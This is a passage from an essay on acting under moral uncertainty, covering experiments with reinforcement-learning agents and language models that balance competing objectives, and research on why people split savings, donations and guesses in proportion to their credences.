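One of the grids shows a difficulty that is easy to miss in a table of options. Before it can push the large man, the agent must lie to his guard. Under utilitarianism the lie itself doesn't matter, while under deontology lying is a minor wrong and pushing is a serious one. Lying and then not pushing is therefore pointless on both theories.

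Yet an agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method, often told the lie and then did not push. Q-learning estimates an action's value by assuming that the best possible action will follow. The utilitarian estimate therefore assumed that the push would come next, which produced a strong vote for the lie. At the next step, the deontological vote against pushing prevailed. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by estimating each action's value from what the agent as a whole would do afterwards.

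People can make the same mistake when they compromise one step at a time. Someone might give up a good job for a cause and then, weighing their values again, decide not to do the work. Wentworth and Lorell's veto committee also voted on one move at a time and missed gains as a result, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent did something that was wrong under both theories.

In these small experiments, Ecoffet and Lehman trained one agent for each variant for 10 million steps and mapped its choices over 300 levels of credence and 300 values of *X*. Nash voting often failed to reach a stable equilibrium. The maps are good evidence of how the rules work in these grids, but weak evidence about whether an agent could learn them in a more complicated world.

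### Ranked theories and shifting credences

Later researchers have questioned whether each theory should have a fixed credence and a numerical score. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues built a planner that works out a course of action from known probabilities. Stakeholders rank the theories, with ties allowed, instead of assigning them credences. One theory can use numbers while another uses a list of duties.

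The planner evaluates each action in hindsight from each of its possible outcomes. If an outcome violates a moral theory, there is a valid objection when another action could have avoided the violation and was less likely to violate the theory. The planner ranks highest the action least likely to lead to a valid objection. For example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has an even chance of saving lives. If the research fails, there is no valid objection, because the research was more likely to save lives than the beauty product was. If the company makes the beauty product, it can be blamed for giving up the chance to save lives.

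Kolker and colleagues tested the planner on the case of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and will get more in two hours. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour, and so only a 16 per cent chance of surviving. If he steals insulin from his neighbour Carla, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 15 per cent chance that only he dies, a 15 per cent chance that only she dies and a 10 per cent chance that both die. If each death has a utility of −10, stealing at once has an expected utility of −5 and waiting has −8.4.

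Suppose one theory gives grounds to object only to deaths and another only to theft, and they rank equally. Waiting leads to a valid objection 84 per cent of the time, and stealing always does. Applied directly, the rule favours waiting, because it counts how often someone could object and ignores how serious the objection is. If the theory concerned with deaths ranks first, Hal should steal. The planner can therefore use theories that have no common scale, but the ranking has to determine much of what credences and stakes determined for Ecoffet and Lehman.

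*Accounting for Context* keeps the credences but lets them vary with the situation and the action. Its main example is FROBO, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital during a blockade. FROBO can save an unconscious patient in one room or a store of insulin in another. It can easily determine that the patient will die without help, but it lacks the time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last. Its designers might therefore multiply the credence in utilitarianism by 0.1 when FROBO evaluates saving the insulin, and leave the credence unchanged when it evaluates saving the patient.

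This is how the robot can end up rejecting an option that is better on every theory. Suppose the two theories start with equal credence and score the rooms as follows:

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Left room | 30 | 2 |
| Right room | 20 | 1 |

The left room is better on both. But after the adjustment and rescaling the credences to add up to 1, utilitarianism has only 9 per cent of the weight for the left room. That room scores about 4.5, and the right room scores 10.5. *Accounting for Context* compares this to Simpson's paradox, in which a treatment works better for both mild and severe cases but looks worse overall because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. On this view, the result shows the limits of methods that ignore context and isn't necessarily a defect.

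That defence is weaker when the problem is a poor forecast. Suppose a utilitarian thought that the figure of 30 had only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and that the insulin would otherwise do no good. They would score the left room at 3. With the original equal credences, the left room would then total 2.5 and the right room 10.5. FROBO would still save the patient, but this would now also be the better choice on utilitarian grounds. Doubts about the blockade are doubts about the facts, so they don't make utilitarianism less likely to be true. Lowering a credence makes more sense in another of the paper's examples, where the people who wrote a rule against vehicles in a park never thought of ambulances.

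### Language models with two things to balance

Developers usually give language-model agents several aims in a written instruction, rather than a separate network for each value. Researchers have begun to test whether these agents keep to all their aims over long runs. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps for each model. At each step, the model received the current numbers and its reward as text, and replied with the amounts to consume or harvest.

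In the first task, the models harvested a resource that grows back. GPT-4o mini let the resource recover and then harvested too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much but did not exhaust it. In the second task, the models had to keep one quantity near a target despite random disturbances, and both mostly succeeded.

With two such quantities, both often failed. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled the task correctly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity until it was 227 units above its target of 100. In another, it raised the dose by 5 units at a time, from 15 to 325. The quantity ended nearly 11,000 units over the target, although the model's reward fell as the quantity moved away from 100.

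The fourth task is closest to the woman dividing money between rent and piano lessons. At each step, the model had 10 units to divide between two objectives, each with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with divisions such as 6 and 4, but from the eleventh step it put all 10 units into the first objective. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. If each objective's value were the square root of its total, the combined value would be 45.2, compared with 49.6 for an even division. A hint to balance the objectives helped, but GPT-4o mini still ended one run with totals of 125 and 1,105.

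Pihlakas and Kuriakose selected these runs to illustrate the failures and didn't report overall failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, a post about the research by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that some runs succeeded to the end, but that models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong. The researchers avoid averages partly because one run may favour the first objective and another the second, which makes the average look balanced. That is a good reason not to average the totals, but counting failed runs would have avoided this problem.

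The models have been described as resembling runaway optimisers. The comparison fits their extreme behaviour, but neither model was maximising the reward it had been given. A competent maximiser would have kept both quantities near their targets, and would have divided the 10 units almost evenly because of the diminishing returns.

One explanation Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest is that the models learned in training to add up rewards linearly, which makes it optimal to put everything into one objective. Another is that a model copies its own recent actions. The second fits some of the runs better. A dose that rises by 5 each time looks like the continuation of a number sequence. In a run with the balancing hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between giving 5 units to each objective and giving 6 to the first and 4 to the second. This closed the second objective's initial lead of 10 units, but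 the model kept alternating, and the first objective finished 88 units ahead. The models didn't need their message history for these tasks, so repeating the runs without it would be a simple test of the second explanation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) likewise argues that pressure from an agent's context can undermine its goals.

Both models were small for their time and are now far behind the best. Larger models of the same period also had trouble with long tasks. Pihlakas and colleagues point to Vending-Bench, a 2025 simulation of running a vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

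Results from 2026 are much better. In *FM-Bench* (2026), language-model agents run a football club for twenty simulated years under four competing demands. Every frontier model reached the end, while scripts that ignored events did not. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5, achieved about 95 per cent of the score of a reference player with privileged information. Language models therefore don't inevitably lose track of several demands over a long run. But a high score on a football game doesn't show whether the same model would balance two quantities for 100 steps, or what it would do if the game's designers hadn't combined the demands into a score.

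### Who decides what counts as a failure?

Each of these tests needs a standard of success, which the researchers chose before training began. Ecoffet and Lehman counted it as a flaw that Nash voting never chose the compromise. Someone who accepts My Favourite Theory would call the same behaviour correct, since the agent did what its most credible theory recommended. More training wouldn't settle that disagreement. Neither would comparing the agents' scores, because an agent that follows MEC perfectly will always do best on the weighted sum, and one that follows the Nash bargaining solution perfectly will always do best on the product.

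Experiments can still change what a reasonable person thinks of a rule. Few people would accept a method that leads an agent to lie for no benefit, so it is useful to know that a plausible training method does this. A rule that can't reach a stable equilibrium in a trolley problem with only two theories is also a poor choice for a real robot, even if it is appealing in theory. But either finding is an objection only when combined with a judgement about what an agent should do.

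How language models handle competing objectives is still partly unknown. An agent that divides its resources evenly may be maximising or following a rule of equal shares. An experimenter could find out which by adding units to one objective from outside. The fourth BioBlue task is a weak version of this test, because one objective starts 10 units ahead. A maximising agent would close the gap before dividing evenly, while an agent following the equal-shares rule would give 5 units to each objective from the start. A larger head start would make the difference easier to see. If the agent turned out to follow the equal-shares rule, its developers could probably train it to maximise instead, but they would need a reason from outside the experiment to consider that an improvement.

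## Investors who split their savings evenly: is proportional balance a bias of its own?

People also divide things evenly, or in proportion to probabilities, when doing so gains them nothing. Economists and psychologists have found this habit in pension savers, in people handing out aid, and in economics students who had taken statistics courses. A donor who gives 60 per cent of her money to one cause because she has 60 per cent credence in the theory behind it may think the split is right only because she has the same habit.

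### Savers and their menus

In many American pension plans, employees decide how to divide their contributions among the funds on offer. Benartzi and Thaler (2001), in *Naive Diversification Strategies in Defined Contribution Saving Plans*, found that some of them spread the money evenly across every fund. The share of their savings in stocks then depends on which funds the plan offers. A saver who does this puts a fifth of her money into stocks if the plan has four bond funds and one stock fund, but four-fifths if it has one bond fund and four stock funds, even though her age, income and tolerance for risk are the same.

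Huberman and Jiang (2006), in *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, found a weaker effect in the records of over half a million savers. The typical saver used three or four funds, whether the plan offered 4 or 59, and fewer than one in a hundred had money in every fund. In plans with ten funds or fewer, people offered a higher proportion of stock funds put more into stocks. In larger plans the correlation disappeared. This test had limited power because the proportion of stock funds varied little between plans, from 56 to 77 per cent for more than nine savers in ten.

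Among the 20,000 or so people who joined in 2001 and used between two and five funds, about a third still split their contributions roughly evenly. Huberman and Jiang point out that this can be rational, since a handful of funds may already hold a good spread of investments.

Experiments on giving are closer to the donor's case. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that people divided money among beneficiaries differently depending on how the options were grouped. Xing, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Partition Dependence in Financial Aid Distribution to Income Categories*, found the same when participants distributed aid to families by income. The effect remained clear in an experiment where the researchers revealed that the income categories were arbitrary.

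### Guessing the colour of a light

If a light is green on 70 per cent of trials and red on the rest, in random order, someone who always guesses green is right 70 per cent of the time. Many people instead guess green on about 70 per cent of trials and red on about 30 per cent, which psychologists call probability matching. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, calculate that a matcher is right 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The matcher does worse because each guess of red has a 30 per cent chance of being right, while a guess of green would have a 70 per cent chance.

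Koehler and James (2009), in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty*, tested this with real money. Students either saw or were told about 40 random draws from a bag, which had produced 30 marbles of one colour and 10 of another. They then guessed the colours of 20 more draws, earning 50 cents for each correct guess. Always guessing the more common colour would earn 7.50 dollars on average, and matching the 3-to-1 ratio would earn 6.25. Of the 102 students in the analysis, 46 matched the ratio exactly and 14 always guessed the more common colour.

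One explanation is that matchers are looking for a pattern, which would be sensible if there were one. But Koehler and James found at least as much matching among students who never saw the order of the draws, or who only had to state how many times they would guess each colour. Saldana and colleagues found better support for the pattern explanation when they compared people with baboons. People matched only when there were two options, and moved towards the best option when a third made patterns harder to look for. The baboons didn't match in either task.

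Economics students also diversify when doing so lowers their expected score. Rubinstein (2002), in *Irrational diversification in multiple decision problems*, asked them to guess the colours of five cards from a deck with 36 green, 25 blue, 22 yellow and 17 brown. Guessing green five times gives 1.8 correct answers on average, but only about 40 per cent of undergraduates did so. About 30 per cent chose two greens and one of each other colour, which gives 1.36.

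The wording of the problem greatly affected people's choices. Rubinstein told another class that a messenger used one of four gates each day, with the same four percentages, and asked where they would put a camera on each of five days. This time 70 per cent chose the most likely gate every day.

People also split in proportion when they divide a resource. Lloyd cites Loomes (1991), *Evidence of a new violation of the independence axiom*, for this finding. Rubinstein describes a later experiment by Loomes, in which people divided 20 green and 20 white balls between two bags, with 20 balls in each. Loomes would then pick bag A with probability 0.65 or bag B with probability 0.35, and draw one ball from it. A green ball won a prize. Putting all the green balls in bag A gives a 65 per cent chance of winning. Most people put 12 to 14 there, and putting 13 there gives only a 54.5 per cent chance.

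A critic who calls proportional balance a bias could mean any of four things:

- It is a rule of thumb that people mistake for a principle.
- Its result depends on how they count their values.
- The weights, and the choice of what to divide, already contain a preference.
- Choosing this rule over its rivals is itself a value judgement, and someone unsure which rule to choose needs a further rule.

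### A habit or a principle?

Some donors do make the matcher's mistake. Suppose a donor wants only to get as much of her money as possible to the best cause, and is 60 per cent confident that this is health and 40 per cent confident that it is climate. The arithmetic is the same as for the rent and the piano lessons. Splitting 100 dollars 60–40 sends an average of 52 dollars to the right cause, while giving it all to health sends an average of 60, so she has no more reason to split than the person guessing the light.

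Defenders of proportional division usually aim instead to give every theory they take seriously some influence on the decision. Experiments on matching can't show whether a moral theory should get a share of that influence, because people guessing the colour of a light have no reason to guess red for its own sake.

They do weaken the appeal to intuition, though. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a proportional response to a case like Distribution, the banker's choice between health and climate charities, might be part of common sense, and that it is especially attractive when the best projects by each theory's standards don't affect each other. That is also when habit would most easily produce a split, so the popularity of the response is poor evidence that it is correct.

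Lloyd replies to this objection that his intuition about the banker survives reflection much better than any intuition he has for splitting under factual uncertainty. This contrast fits Rubinstein's report that students recognise the mistake once he has explained it. But Koehler and James's results show that a wrong intuition can survive some reflection. After the game, they described both strategies to the players and asked which would earn more. Of the 46 matchers, 18 now ranked always guessing the more common colour higher, and the other 28 still preferred matching. Lloyd has thought about the question far longer than they had, but nobody can check his answer as Rubinstein checks a student's, because the calculation requires a common scale for the two theories, and Lloyd denies that there is one.

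This denial is also part of his second reply, that moral uncertainty differs from factual uncertainty, so a response can be irrational in one case and rational in the other. Someone guessing the colour of a light knows what a correct guess is worth, but someone unsure between two moral theories may have no unit that applies to both. If Lloyd is right about that, the evidence on matching doesn't carry over to moral theories, though much of the contrast with factual uncertainty disappears if the theories do share a unit.

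An experiment could help to show whether donors split their money out of habit or on principle. Researchers could ask some donors to divide a year's budget between the two causes, and ask others to name one cause for each month's gift. They could also vary the list, so that some donors saw four climate charities and one health charity. If donors with the same credences divided their money very differently, the way researchers posed the question would explain much of the difference.

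Kubanek (2024), in *Matching provides efficient decisions*, simulated many kinds of choice and found that the habit of dividing effort in proportion to the worth of each option usually does nearly as well as possible. For example, suppose that rent is worth 0.6 times the square root of its share of a budget, and lessons are worth 0.4 times the square root of their share. The best split gives rent 69 per cent, for a total value of 0.721. A proportional 60–40 split gives 0.718, or 99.5 per cent of the maximum, while spending everything on rent gives 0.6.

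Saldana and colleagues also give an evolutionary argument, which they credit to Brennan and Lo. Suppose that in 70 per cent of years only animals that make choice *a* can breed, and in the other years only those that choose *b*. If every animal chose *a*, the species would die out in the first year that favoured *b*. If a fraction *f* chooses *a*, the population's long-run growth depends on 0.7 ln *f* + 0.3 ln(1 − *f*), which is highest at *f* = 0.7. This is the Kelly betting formula again. It works because gains multiply from year to year and one bad year hits every animal that chose wrongly, whereas in the light experiment each correct guess simply adds to the total.

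Both arguments favour matching because it gets good results when returns diminish or gains multiply. A maximiser can accept them and match in those conditions. They don't support the view that each value should get its share whatever the returns.

### Splitting one value into ten

A donor has 1,100 dollars and cares about people and animals. If she gives each value an equal share, each receives 550 dollars. She then writes a more careful list, replacing "animals" with ten species. She now has eleven values at 100 dollars each, so people get 100 dollars and animals get 1,000. As with the pension savers, the split changed only because the list did.

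Setting shares in proportion to credence avoids this problem. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in a theory that only people matter and 40 per cent in a theory that only animals do. If she divides the second theory into ten versions, each favouring a different species, the ten credences must still add up to 40 per cent.

| Rule | People | Animals in total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares, two values | $550 | $550 |
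| Equal shares, animals listed as ten species | $100 | $1,000 |
| Credence shares, two theories | $660 | $440 |
| Credence shares, animal theory in ten versions | $660 | $440 |

So the charge of bias is correct when a donor gives equal shares, but not when she gives shares in proportion to her credences, provided those credences are coherent. If she set her credences by giving a little to each theory on a list, she could repeat the savers' mistake before dividing her donation.

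Some other rules give different results depending on how many parts a value is divided into, even when its total weight stays the same. In Garrabrant's example of the five worlds, dividing the wish to play video games into five parts without changing its total weight changed how much the person worked. Maximisers can also miscount, like the tenant who scored a flat's location three times.

Desires are harder to count than theories. At most one version of a moral theory can be true, so the credences in its versions can't add up to more than the credence in the theory. But a woman can want piano lessons, want to play well and want company on Tuesday evenings all at once. If she scores these desires separately, the three scores need not add up to the score she would have given "piano" as a single desire.

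### What fixes the weight of a desire?

In *Allocation among multiple selves*, Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer (2025) model a person as three selves. Hot is drawn to treats, Cold takes a longer view, and Ego cares only about how satisfied the other two are. Ego divides the budget between Hot and Cold, and each spends its share. Because Hot and Cold share a body, each benefits from whatever the other buys.

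In their worked example, Hot would like to spend 70 per cent of the whole budget on the treat, and Cold 40 per cent. Suppose the treat is chocolate, the rest of the budget goes on groceries, and Ego gives each self 50 of the 100 dollars available. If each self bought its favourite mix, the person would get 35 + 20 = 55 dollars' worth of chocolate. But Cold expects Hot to buy plenty of chocolate, so Cold buys only groceries. Hot, for a similar reason, buys only chocolate, and the person gets 50 dollars' worth of each.

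Liu and colleagues prove that this happens for a wide range of tastes. Ego always picks a division where each self buys only one good, and neither gets the combination it likes best. An observer who judged the selves by their purchases would think Hot had no interest in groceries.

In the model, a larger share of the budget also doesn't always bring more influence. If Ego gives Cold only 20 dollars, Cold spends them on groceries. Hot then buys 70 dollars' worth of chocolate and 10 of groceries, which produces exactly the mix Hot would have bought with the whole budget. In this example, Cold's share affects the outcome only between 30 and 60 dollars, because at 60 Cold already has its ideal mix.

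Ego's choice depends on the weight it gives to each self's satisfaction. If a unit of each good costs a dollar and the weights are equal, Ego would give Cold about 44 dollars. If the weight on Cold is 0.6, Ego would give it about 48. Liu and colleagues describe this weight as a stable preference, and their model includes no account of where it comes from or whether it is a good one.

The weights people give their different selves may change over time. Liu and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Cherchye and colleagues, who found that people's purchases of healthy food fall from January to December each year and explained this by a changing weight on the healthy self. Someone who wants to divide her budget fairly between her two selves has to decide whether to use January's weight or December's. Preferring January's because she was thinking more clearly then may be reasonable, but it means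 favouring Cold.

She could instead ask herself what she would trade. Her answers depend on what she already has, and she can infer weights from them only by assuming a formula. Suppose her preferences between rent and lessons follow the product *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4, where she spends *x* dollars on rent and *y* on lessons. If she spends $60 on rent and $40 on lessons, she would give up one dollar of rent for another dollar of lessons. Someone who assumed a weighted sum would conclude that her weights are equal. If she spends $80 and $20, she would give up $2.67 of rent for another dollar of lessons, and the same person would infer weights of 0.27 for rent and 0.73 for lessons. Recovering the weights 0.6 and 0.4 requires assuming the product formula from the start.

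This charge seems right for desires, but it applies to the maximiser's weights too. Proportional division at least limits the loss when those weights are wrong. Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for rent and 0.4 for lessons, value grows linearly with spending, and the woman believes the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. If she maximised the weighted sum, she would spend everything on lessons and score 40 out of a possible 60. If she divided in proportion, she would score 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 55 = 49. But when her weights are right, proportional division scores 8 points less than maximising.

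This is less of a problem for moral theories. A donor's credences may be rough, but arguments and evidence can correct them, and she doesn't get to choose them to suit the budget she wants.

### What is being divided?

Even a donor with perfect weights has to decide how much money to divide by them. Suppose someone earns 50,000 dollars a year and has set aside 5,000 for charity. She has equal credence in two theories. Under one, she should give everything she can to health charities, and under the other, she should spend it on her family. Health charities get 2,500 dollars if she divides the 5,000, but 25,000 if she divides her whole income. By setting aside a tenth of her income, she had largely decided between the two theories before dividing anything.

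Lloyd's property rights theory addresses this problem by giving each theory's representative a starting share of all the donor's resources. These must include time as well as money, and Liu and colleagues suggest that Ego could also divide attention. Dividing each resource correctly also matters less when representatives can trade hours for money, as Kathleen's did. A foundation that fixes each worldview's budget and forbids swaps can't correct a poor division this way, and the exchange rates implied by its grants can shift from year to year.

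A donor who divides only her charity budget could still defend this by arguing that the family already has a claim to the other 45,000 dollars. But that is a moral view, and the other theory probably rejects it.

### A rule for choosing rules

A donor may be unsure whether to follow MEC, My Favourite Theory or proportional division, which lead to different gifts. Suppose she has 60 per cent credence in MEC, under which she would give everything to health, and 40 per cent in proportional division, under which she would give health 60 per cent. If she divides her money between the rules in proportion to her credences, health gets 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60 = 84 per cent, but she is then using one of the disputed rules to decide between them. If she maximises instead, and the stakes are equal under both rules, she should follow MEC, which she finds more credible, and give everything to health.

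She now has to choose between 84 and 100 per cent. If she keeps the same credences, she chooses between 93.6 and 100 in the next round and between 97.4 and 100 in the one after that, so the answers approach 100. If her credences were reversed, with 60 per cent in proportional division, the same procedure would settle at about 71 per cent, which neither rule recommended at first. The regress is harmless in these two cases because she has only two rules and never changes her credences or her estimate of the stakes. With more rules, or with doubts about the procedure itself, it might never settle.

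Lloyd uses the regress as an objection to treating moral uncertainty just like factual uncertainty. Suppose one programme has an even chance of saving 100 people and another is certain to save 40. Some moral theories favour the gamble, because it saves 50 on average, and more cautious theories favour the certain 40. If the two kinds of uncertainty work alike, a donor who is unsure how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain must also be unsure how cautious to be when she is uncertain between moral theories. She would then be unsure how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Lloyd argues that if she rejects the analogy, she can be certain that his property rights theory is correct, however unsure she is about risk.

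This removes one obstacle to certainty but doesn't give a reason for it. A careful reader of the debate will probably have some doubt about both Lloyd's theory and MEC. The regress is therefore a problem for anyone who isn't certain of a rule, and it gives neither side an advantage.

### The maximiser's scale is a choice too

Defenders of proportional division can make a similar charge against maximisers, whose result can depend on the common scale they use, as it did for the donor who could count in human years or in hen-years. Lloyd discusses two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts only human welfare and one that also counts animal welfare. MacAskill and colleagues think it obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both, since the two versions disagree only about animals. Lloyd answers that human welfare could just as well matter less on the second version, because it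 is no longer the only thing that counts.

Suppose a donor has equal credence in the two versions and can fund one of two grants. One saves a person. The other helps animals and is three times as valuable if animals count. On MacAskill and colleagues' scale, saving the person scores 1 on both versions, averaging 1, and helping the animals scores 0 and 3, averaging 1.5, so the donor should fund the animal grant. Now suppose a human life matters only a quarter as much on the version that counts animals. Saving the person then scores 1 and 0.25, averaging 0.625, and helping the animals scores 0 and 0.75, averaging 0.375, so the donor should save the person.

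MacAskill and colleagues' scale seems more natural, because learning that hens can suffer wouldn't usually make someone think her neighbour's death mattered less. But that is a judgement about what matters, and the maximiser can't derive it from the VNM axioms. The maximiser may lack even this much guidance when comparing theories that have less in common, such as utilitarianism and a rule against lying.

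How much this reply supports proportional division depends on the case. In the light experiment, the maximiser doesn't have to choose a scale, since 50 cents is worth the same whichever colour wins it. A saver with one retirement to pay for is in much the same position. For a donor unsure which moral theory is right, both methods require a judgement that evidence can't supply. Maximising requires deciding how much is at stake on each theory, while dividing by credence requires deciding that the stakes shouldn't affect the shares.
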